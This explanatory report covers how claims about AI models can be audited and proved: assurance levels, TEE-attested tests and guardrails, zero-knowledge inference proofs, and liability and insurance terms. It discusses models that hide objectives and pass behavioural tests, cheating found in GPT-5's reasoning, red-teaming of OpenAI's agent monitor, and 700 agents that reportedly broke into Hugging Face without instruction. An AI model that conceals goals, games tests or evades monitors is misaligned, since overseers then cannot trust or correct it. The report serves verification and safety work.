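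*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes turning good practice of this kind into rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. The paper's lead author works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and three co-authors are from METR, so the people proposing the profession would be among its first members.

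METR has no contract with the readers of its free public reports, so a reader who relies on a mistaken one would usually have nobody to sue. The main penalty for a careless evaluator is a loss of reputation, which happens only if somebody finds the mistake. Redactions therefore weaken the evaluator's incentive to be careful as well as the reader's ability to check the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could check the evidence without giving it to competitors. Some laws will soon require outside audits, as a later section explains.

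### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access to a particular system, plus company documents | Much of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a view of risks across the whole company | Less of what the company says, since the auditor checks more of it |
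| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes | Few of the company's statements |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | As little as possible |

"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the best of current practice as of January 2026 and recommends it for all leading developers. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

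METR's November assessment does not clearly match any one level on this scale. Its access to unreleased scores and training data went well beyond AAL-1. But the assessment covered only one question, relied on records that Anthropic supplied, and did not verify how the company uses its computing power. METR would have struggled to detect a careful omission from those records. METR calls its work an assessment, and calling it an audit of Anthropic would be misleading.

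An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. That would have been useful for the August Risk Report. Its claim that acceleration had not reached a factor of 2 was borderline when Anthropic made it, and within three months the company told investors it had met that threshold.

### What behavioural tests can't settle

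Seth and Sankarapu argue that more access would not help if it produced only behavioural test results, because a model with a hidden objective can pass such tests by concealing that objective.

A short calculation shows when this is right. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective. A harmless model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

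0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If a dangerous model can always hide its objective, q is 1 and a passing model still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the evaluator learns nothing from the test. If the dangerous model slips up and reveals its objective half the time, that chance falls to about 5%, and at q = 0.1 it falls to about 1%. Repeating the test helps only if the slips are independent. A model that reliably recognises tests will keep passing them.

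The argument is sound for a model that conceals perfectly, but behavioural tests may still be useful for real models, which make mistakes. However, nobody knows q. An evaluator can train a model to hide an objective and measure how often a test catches it, but a model that learned to hide by itself may be better at it. Cotra raises the related problem that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

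Evidence from inside the model can help evaluators. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But written reasoning may be incomplete, and the probes that Seth and Sankarapu favour need access to weights and activations. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, so the two papers largely agree on the remedy.

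The best reply is that a developer may not need to show that its model has no hidden objective if it can show that its safeguards would stop the model from acting on one. Testers can examine this directly by attempting sabotage themselves, or instructing a model to, and counting how often the monitoring catches it. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies such safeguards, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, according to Bot Mutiny, but METR has not verified this.

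The result holds only if the testers attack at least as skilfully as the model would, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. It also covers only places where the monitoring runs, which excludes stolen weights. Within those limits, a contract could state the claim and an auditor could test it, whereas a warranty that a model has no hidden objective would promise something the developer itself can't check.

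## Proving that a particular model passed a particular test

Even a sound evaluation describes one model on the day of the test. Suppose a clinic reads that a language model gave harmful answers to only 2% of the questions in a safety test, and buys access to the model for a service that advises patients. The clinic can't tell whether anybody ran the test as described, or whether the model now answering its patients is the one that was tested.

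A provider may change the model after a good score to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting off long prompts, or limiting how much the model reasons. If the provider makes such changes for only a small share of requests, customers can't detect them from the replies. Some of these changes leave the weights untouched, so a useful proof has to cover the settings as well as the weights.

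### Running the test inside a TEE

In *Attestable Audits*, four researchers at the University of Cambridge use a TEE to tie a test score to the model that earned it. Their protocol works roughly like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A TEE starts from a public disk image and creates an encryption key in protected memory. The chip signs a report on both, so everyone can check where they are sending their files.
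3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The TEE decrypts everything, takes fingerprints of the weights, code and questions, and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where hostile code can't interfere with the rest of the machine.
5. Only an overall score leaves the TEE. The chip signs a statement that binds the score to the fingerprints, and the statement goes into a public log.
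6. To serve customers, a TEE loads the model and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the score.

Step 6 lets the clinic find out which model it is using, which an ordinary test report does not. The clinic could also keep the signed statements and produce them in a dispute. The researchers give a similar example in which the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court after an accident that the model driving the car had been through the audit.

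Step 3 helps evaluators keep their questions secret. Epoch AI, which withholds some of its mathematics problems from OpenAI, could run them this way on a model whose weights OpenAI would never hand over, without needing anyone to promise not to train on the problems.

### What the prototype measured

The Cambridge team built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, a summarization benchmark, and ToxicChat, which contains prompts that may provoke toxic replies. They stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 so that it would fit in the enclave's memory.

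| | TEE, compressed model | Same number of processor cores without a TEE, compressed model | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that an attested test costs 21.7 times as much as a test on a GPU, but its own prices give about 48 times ($5.80 / $0.12). The 21.7 figure is the cost of a test on an ordinary processor without a TEE, relative to a GPU.

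Both figures make the TEE look worse than it is. The TEE itself reduced speed by only a tenth, although it needed a machine that costs twice as much. The rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and newer GPUs have a protected mode that slows them only a little when the software is well tuned.

The absolute cost of a test is also small. If each of 500 replies takes 200 tokens, the prototype would generate the benchmark's 100,000 tokens in about 15 hours for $5.80, which would not deter a serious developer from running a safety test. But 1.84 tokens per second would be far too slow for serving every customer, so the speed of protected GPUs matters much more for step 6 than for the test.

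A TEE can compress a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The paper suggests that a developer could then serve the full model, relying on an audit of the compressed one. But the signature doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. A developer who wants to make a safety claim should test the version it serves.

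The clinic still has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the server, because the physical attacks on TEEs described earlier would let a cheat forge the signed score. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on several makers' chips so customers can choose which signature to trust. This makes a forged score less likely but increases the risk to the developer, since a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the weights.

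### Attesting that a safety filter ran

A provider may not want to repeat an audit every time it changes its product. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead attest only that a reply passed through a named guardrail, a filter that checks what an AI agent writes or does and blocks what breaks its rules.

The guardrail's code is public, but the agent's instructions stay secret. A trusted execution environment (TEE) loads a program containing the guardrail and fingerprints it before loading the private agent. All the agent's messages have to go through this program. For each reply, the chip signs the program's fingerprint together with a fingerprint of the user's message and the reply. The user can compute the program's expected fingerprint from the public code and compare it with the signed one.

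Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a chatbot on Telegram. They used two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 for harmful content and a fact-checking tool called Loki. To simulate cheating, they edited the guardrail's code 10 times, changed a byte of the signed statement 100 times and altered the reply 100 times. The user's check detected every change.

Replies and filtering took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, depending on the task. Signing added a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01, which adds about $130 a month. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist running a free chatbot probably wouldn't think it worth paying for.

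Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. In their measurements, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. The unsafe replies it missed would still carry a valid signature. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and try different wording until some gets through. They give the example of a financial news agent that fools its guardrail and then presents users with misleading advice and a genuine proof.

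Another weakness of their experiments is that Llama Guard ran outside the TEE, at an online service that the program called, as did GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent. The signature therefore shows that the program sent text to that service and acted on the answer, but not which model the service ran, which was the clinic's original problem. The paper leaves users to decide whether to trust such services. A provider could avoid the issue by running the filter's model inside the TEE, on a larger machine.

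### A zero-knowledge proof with two weights

A cryptographic proof removes the chip maker from the list of parties to trust. A toy model with two secret weights, a = 2 and b = 3, is enough to show the principle. When someone asks it a question consisting of two numbers, x and y, it answers

a × x + b × y

The public test has a single question, x = 1 and y = 2, and the correct answer is 8.

To commit to the weights, the developer picks a random "blinding number" for each, here 1 for a and 3 for b. It calculates 2 to the power of the weight, times 3 to the power of the blinding number, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23:

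commitment to a: 2² × 3¹ = 12, remainder 12

commitment to b: 2³ × 3³ = 216, remainder 9

The developer now runs the model on the test and gets 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The developer then puts the blinding numbers through the same formula, gets 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and sends the clinic both results.

The clinic combines the two published commitments, using the test question as the exponents, and compares the outcome with what the developer sent:

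12¹ × 9² = 972, remainder 6

2⁸ × 3⁷ = 559,872, remainder 6

The remainders match because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the commitments combine as the weights inside them do. The clinic has evidence that the committed weights gave the answer 8. It knows that a + 2b = 8, as it would from any honest answer, but it has not learned the weights themselves, because the blinding numbers make each commitment consistent with any value.

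With such small numbers, a cheat could easily find a false answer that passes. For example, claiming 7 with a blinding number of 3 would pass, because 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456 also leaves a remainder of 6. Real systems use numbers so large that no computer could find such an answer in a reasonable time.

### From two weights to 400 billion

A language model also multiplies hidden values by each other and applies functions that are not simple sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how provers handle both. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover's reply halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For the other functions, the prover uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every input-output pair in the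 computation appears in the table.

The verifier does little work, but the prover has to process every intermediate value in the model and use exact whole-number arithmetic, for which AI chips are poorly suited. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed almost 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Provers have become much faster in 2026. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for whole replies from very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to the clinic's situation, because an auditor chooses the inputs and the developer proves how well its committed model predicts them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles a mid-sized open model. The largest is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then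 prove that each response came from it.

| System | Largest model in the tests | Tokens proved per second | Time compared with running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion parameters | 1.4 | 24 to about 1,000 times | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 4, for the main operations only | Not given | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 41 to 50 times | No |
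| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | 71 to 93 times | Yes |

The researchers used different hardware and security settings, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. The reported speeds do seem reliable, since Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on their own machine and got 89% of its reported speed at the same setting.

Model size is probably no longer the main obstacle at 401 billion parameters, though leading developers don't publish the size of their models. Text length is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, or two to three pages, and Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384. An AI agent that spends a day on a software project reads and writes far more than that. FlashProve also proved a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that was already well behind the frontier in November 2026.

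Short tests are within reach. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a window of text. That suits a multiple-choice exam with one-letter answers. With 500 questions of one window each, the proofs would take

500 × 1,024 / 111 ≈ 4,600 seconds

or about 77 minutes on a single H100 GPU. At $2 an hour, the developer would pay less than $3 to prove its score to anyone who cared to check. Solberg notes that FlashProve can also check every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to pick their words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

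### Proving what customers receive

A proved test score doesn't help the clinic if the provider then serves a different model. The provider would also have to prove that its everyday replies come from the model it committed to for the test. Solberg puts the cost of proving one 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so a company with a million such requests a day would spend $64,000 daily on proofs.

The provider could instead prove a random sample of its replies. Suppose customers demand proofs for one reply in 1,000, and choose which ones only after receiving the replies. Proving would then cost $64 a day. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, at least one of the 1,000 demands would almost certainly fall on one of those replies, by the same arithmetic as for random checks of servers. At a substitution rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be 63%. The provider would have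 no valid proof for such a reply, so sampling is attractive, provided the contract treats a missing proof as a breach.

However, an honest provider may also have no proof to offer. Chatbots normally run on floating-point arithmetic, which produces the same small rounding differences that complicate re-runs of training. FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, and the two versions sometimes choose different words. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the 6.8% rate also applied to the model's own replies, and each position were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time.

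The provider can solve this by testing and serving the whole-number version, but its customers would then get a slightly worse model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B is 8.3% worse on a standard measure of predicting text, although the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals on a knowledge exam and a mathematics test.

Song instead leaves the provider's ordinary software unchanged. The provider commits to a record of the computation behind each reply, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within normal rounding error. The guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples. Song has demonstrated complete proofs only on small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took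 seven and a half minutes. The design is promising but not yet an alternative to FlashProve for large models.

A commitment to weights can also be limited in how many times it can be used. Sable's is an ordinary hash tree, which anyone can recompute for an open model. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but limits each commitment to 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million windows in batches of 24. After that, the developer needs a new commitment and some way to show that it contains the weights that were tested.

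The proving software needs scrutiny too. Xia and colleagues found that in a public version of zkLLM, a proof still passed the check after somebody had changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A customer relying on that software would have had no more assurance than a bare promise gives. The FlashProve team used a computer to check the mathematics of their protocol, which rules out errors in the design, but they only tested the program that implements it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the code is now public, so others can look for such mistakes.

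### Replicas and fingerprints

If several parties can have the weights, there are much cheaper checks. In replicated execution, two or more companies run the same model on the same prompt, and a referee settles any disagreement:

1. Each company computes its reply and commits to the state of the computation after every step.
2. If the replies match, the customer accepts them.
3. If they differ, the referee asks for both companies' states halfway through. If those agree, the error came later, and otherwise earlier. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left.
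4. The referee recomputes that step and rejects the reply of whoever got it wrong.

For a computation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds, so the referee needs very little computing power. The customer pays for at least one extra copy of the work, which is far less than a 70-fold overhead, but has to trust that at least one of the companies is honest. If they all collude on the same false reply, the referee never gets involved. The companies must also use arithmetic that gives exactly the same result everywhere, or honest companies would dispute results that differ only by rounding.

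Statistical fingerprints need only one provider. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends its reply with a fingerprint, a short summary of some of the model's internal values. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. The fingerprint is designed to stay similar when the values are similar, because the slightest difference in rounding would completely change a cryptographic one. Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because a model can process finished text all at once but must write new text token by token.

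A fingerprint should expose a provider that swaps in a different model, but a small enough change to the weights could stay within the margin allowed for rounding. A stricter threshold detects smaller changes but will falsely flag honest providers more often.

Both methods require the clinic to have its own copy of the model to compare with, so they work for open models, which anyone can download, but not for Claude or GPT. Song points out that the clinic would also need the provider's hidden instructions to the model. A developer could give the weights to a government institute and let it do the checking, but every additional copy has to be guarded against theft.

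### The routes compared

| Route | Whom or what the customer must trust | Extra cost | Privacy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested test in a TEE | The chip maker, the people guarding the server, and whoever reviewed the code | Often a few per cent on new GPUs, 48-fold in the 2025 prototype | Hides the weights and the questions | Prototype, on chips already for sale |
| Attested guardrail | The same, plus any outside service the program calls | Replies 25–38% slower, on a dearer server | Hides the agent's instructions, but the guardrail must be public | Working demonstration |
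| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proving software | 71 to 93 times the running time for FlashProve | Hides the weights | Research prototypes, short texts |
| Replicated execution | At least one honest company, and the referee | One or more extra runs | Every company sees the weights and the prompt | Research systems, mainly for open models |
| Statistical fingerprint | The verifier and its threshold | Part of an extra run | The verifier sees the weights and the prompt | Usable for open models |

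For a closed model today, the attested test is the most practical choice. A clinic whose main worry is a provider cutting corners can accept the test's weaknesses, because few such providers would take a server apart to steal a signing key. A government that distrusts both the developer and the chip maker has more reason to wait for zero-knowledge proofs, or to pay for them now on the few tests that matter most.

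TEEs and cryptographic proofs can also support each other. A developer could serve customers from a TEE and cryptographically prove a random sample of the replies. Someone who stole the chip's key could forge its signatures, but would fail the first time a customer demanded a proof. This works only if the TEE runs the same whole-number version of the model that the proofs use.

### A poor test, honestly run

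All five routes establish that a certain computation took place. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching proofs to the actions of AI agents, and notes that such a proof shows that an action meets a formal specification, not that the specification is the right one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car that has to stop at stop signs. A proof can establish that the car's program computed its decision correctly from the camera's images. But if the program can't recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the car won't stop, even though the proof is valid.

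Xia and colleagues describe a subtler case. A provider can choose weights that make most of a large model's computation trivial, so that a much smaller program gives the same answers. The proof still verifies. This matters less to the clinic, because the model would still have had to pass the safety test. It matters a lot to a customer who was paying for a large model, expecting its size to bring abilities the test didn't cover.

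A developer can also mislead people with nothing but true scores. Suppose a model gives toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts, and the developer runs 20 attested tests with 500 fresh prompts each. The results will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.024 × 0.976 / 500) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The best of the 20 results will typically be around 1.1%. If the developer publishes only that one, the signature is genuine, but the model looks less than half as toxic as it is. A public log that records every test when it starts, and not only when it produces a score, would show that 19 results are missing.

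A log doesn't help if the test contains the wrong questions. A model that refuses blunt requests for dangerous advice, but answers the same requests when a user disguises them as fiction, would get a perfect score on a test made up only of blunt requests. The clinic's patients will mostly ask about symptoms and doses, which neither MMLU nor ToxicChat was designed to cover. The TEE in *Attestable Audits* can run any test that the parties agree on, so the clinic could write a few hundred questions and ask the developer to test the model on those instead.

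## What a broken contract costs: liability caps, indemnities and insurance

A model can pass the clinic's own test and still give a patient a dangerous answer a month later. The clinic would then try to recover its loss under the contract, but it would probably recover very little if it had accepted the provider's standard terms.

### Three standard contracts

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its Customer Agreement on 1 June 2026. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service are undated, but ConductAtlas, a website that summarises such documents, describes a version that took effect on 17 June 2025. OpenAI's Services Agreement is numbered 050125, which suggests a date of 1 May 2025. Evaluators, data suppliers and large customers who negotiate their own terms mostly keep their contracts private.

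| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it warrants | Nothing about the service, though it promises "reasonable and appropriate" security measures | Only that it has the authority to sign | The service will match its documentation in all important respects |
| What it disclaims | That the service is free of errors, or that the customer's content is secure | That the service or its answers are accurate, complete or free of errors | That the service meets the customer's needs, or that its answers are accurate |
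| Liability cap | 12 months' payments for the service at fault | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, money the customer owes, and liability that the law doesn't allow anyone to limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, money the customer owes, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

All three companies provide their services "as is", apart from the promises they expressly make. They also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it breaks its security or confidentiality commitments, but the customer still can't recover more than a year's payments. Anthropic promises not to train its models on customers' content, but the cap applies to that promise too, so a hospital whose letters ended up in the training data could recover a year's fees at most.

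AWS also excludes liability for "the value of your content", which for a developer renting its servers includes model weights. If somebody stole the weights through AWS's fault, a developer on these terms could perhaps recover the cost of the investigation, but not the value of the model. Amazon's guarantee about staff access to Nitro is presumably subject to the same limits.

Anthropic's terms replace all other understandings about the service, and they don't list the system card among the documents that form the contract. The card's safety findings are therefore public statements that no customer can enforce as a warranty. OpenAI's warranty is more useful because a customer can check the service against its documentation, although software documentation usually describes features rather than safety.

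Anthropic also stipulates that neither side counts as the drafter, so a customer can't argue that an ambiguous term should be read against Anthropic. Disputes with either developer go to arbitration, which is usually private, so a customer who proves a breach may leave no public record for later customers to use.

### Following a $40 million loss

Suppose a software company pays Anthropic $1 million a year. The State of AI reports that more than a thousand businesses spend at least that much. The company builds a tool that drafts medication instructions and sells it to a hospital group for $3 million a year, capping its own liability at 12 months' fees. Anthropic's model gets some doses wrong, and the injured patients win $40 million from the hospital group.

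| Who pays | Pays out | Recovers at most | Is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | $40 million | $3 million from the software company | $37 million |
| Software company | $3 million | $1 million from Anthropic | $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $1 million from its cloud host, if the host caused the error | $0 to $1 million |

The recoveries in the table are the best case. To get its $1 million, the software company has to show that Anthropic broke a promise or was negligent. Anthropic never promised accurate answers, and it tells customers in its terms to check factual statements before relying on them. An arbitrator might also class the patients' claims as an indirect loss, in which case the software company would get nothing.

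The hospital group therefore bears over 90% of the loss, though it knows less about the model than anyone above it in the chain. If the group runs out of money, the patients go uncompensated.

The patients signed none of these contracts, so the caps don't bind them and they could sue the developer or its cloud host directly. But the standard terms shift some of that liability to the customer. AWS requires customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims over their use of its services, and the cap doesn't apply to that duty. OpenAI requires the same for claims related to a customer's application. If the tool had run on an OpenAI model and the patients had sued OpenAI, the software company would have owed OpenAI the whole judgment. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks its rules.

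Anthropic's cap, C in the earlier condition for deterrence, is only $1 million for this customer. But the cap applies to each customer separately, so a breach that harmed all of them could cost Anthropic up to a year's revenue. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could pay every customer's claim up to the cap, so its assets matter only for claims outside the cap.

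### Why copyright claims get an indemnity

Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their use of Claude, its answers or its training data violates someone's intellectual property, and pays any judgment without a cap. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, give business customers a similar indemnity for the output of its models. Neither company indemnifies customers when a model injures a patient or deletes a database. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

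One explanation is that copyright losses are easier to estimate. Anthropic settled with authors for about $3,000 per pirated book, and US law sets a range of damages per work. Insurers also have some cases to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involve companies that only use AI. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens when hospitals act on a model's mistakes.

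The developer also has more control over what causes copyright infringement than over what causes harm when an answer is used. It chooses the training data and can filter out answers that reproduce protected text, but it can't control whether a customer shows an answer to a novelist or a nurse.

The exclusions support this explanation. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply if the claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to an answer, or from combining it with other technology. OpenAI's doesn't apply if the customer switched off a filter or ignored a citation. The customer controls all of these causes. Anthropic also excludes patented inventions that appear in an answer, and no developer could easily check every piece of generated code against millions of patents.

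Estimating copyright losses is still hard. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its planned stock-market listing, disclosed its uncapped indemnities, and that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion settlement. Another reason for Anthropic to offer the indemnity is that the terms let it choose the lawyers and run the defence. A publisher that sues a customer over Claude's output threatens Anthropic's whole business, and Anthropic would rather fight that case itself than leave it to a customer who might lose badly.

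A developer fully controls whether it serves the model it tested, yet neither contract expressly warrants that it will. Breaching such a warranty would cost the developer at most a year's fees per customer, so the most likely reason it is missing is that too few customers have insisted on it.

### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

The hospital group might hope its insurers would pay the $37 million. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers ended about twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

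In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons describes one of these, form CG4047, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies.

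The phrase "arising out of" will cause disputes. If a nurse fails to check a dose that the software drafted, the parties could disagree about whether the injury arose out of the software, the nurse's mistake, or both. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Policies that don't mention AI are little better for the customer. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' wording still doesn't mention it, which could also lead to disputed claims.

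Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can usually pay one customer's claim from many customers' premiums because few customers have a disaster in the same year, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of them at once. Lyons gives the smaller example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

### Policies for AI failures, and the AIUC-1 standard

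Other companies now sell the cover that ordinary policies leave out. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms whose AI agents cause losses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A month earlier a start-up called Harbor announced $10 million in funding to deal with the same risks (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*).

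The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check a company's controls against it, and testers try to make the agent fail. The underwriters want to know how often an agent leaks data, invents facts or follows jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), Lovable, whose agents write software, became the first coding platform with the certificate in August 2026, and the certificate comes with cover from underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

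### Do insurers check?

*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short piece by a business adviser, takes the optimistic view that "the premium becomes the audit." An insurer loses money if it believes a false claim about a model, so it has a better reason to check than a customer who can only sue for a year's fees. There is some evidence that insurers do check. Armilla, a Canadian company that began selling AI cover through Lloyd's in 2025, assesses a model's performance before insuring it and pays out if the performance later drops below an agreed, measurable level.

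In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber insurance policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Travelers had relied on this signed statement, much as a chip seller relies on an end-user certificate, and found out only after the attack that it was largely untrue. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the manufacturer to bear the loss.

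A rough calculation with invented odds shows when an insurer is likely to audit a customer. Suppose a policy covers $5 million and the chance of a full claim is 2% a year. The expected claim is $100,000 a year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lowest level of audit costs at least $300,000, so the insurer will send a questionnaire instead. With $300 million of cover and the same odds, the expected claim is $6 million, and a $600,000 audit pays for itself if it reduces that by a tenth. Insurers of small firms will therefore rely mostly on what their customers tell them, unless many insurers share the cost of the tests. This is the best argument for a standard like AIUC-1, because one set of tests on an agent could serve the insurers of every company that uses that agent.

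Insurers also have to ask for the right evidence. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so the figure supports its business, but it is plausible that a password policy wouldn't stop a model from making up a medication dose.

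An insurer also has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, it pays the same amount whether an accident does $300 million of damage or $300 billion.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Damages from the largest harms could exceed the combined assets of the developer and its insurers. Economists call a party in this position "judgment-proof" because it can't pay the full damages a court awards against it. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, though Semafor describes that figure as disputed. Some developers have considered setting aside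 investors' money to pay claims themselves, according to Econofact.

Suppose a misused model helped cause a pandemic that killed a million people. At $10 million per life, slightly less than the figure US agencies use, the harm would be $10 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover 1.3% of it. A developer that weighed only its own possible payments would spend far too little on preventing such an event. Anthropic's owners would also lose the company, which investors have valued at $965 billion, but that is less than a tenth of the harm.

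Liability also fails when nobody can trace the cause. Suppose a fraudster uses one of five similar models, all with careless safeguards, and the victim can't tell which. Each developer is 20% likely to be responsible, and civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the victim may recover nothing from any of them. Liability can be unclear even when the source is known. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) describes 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days without human instruction. Standard cyber policies did not make clear who was liable.

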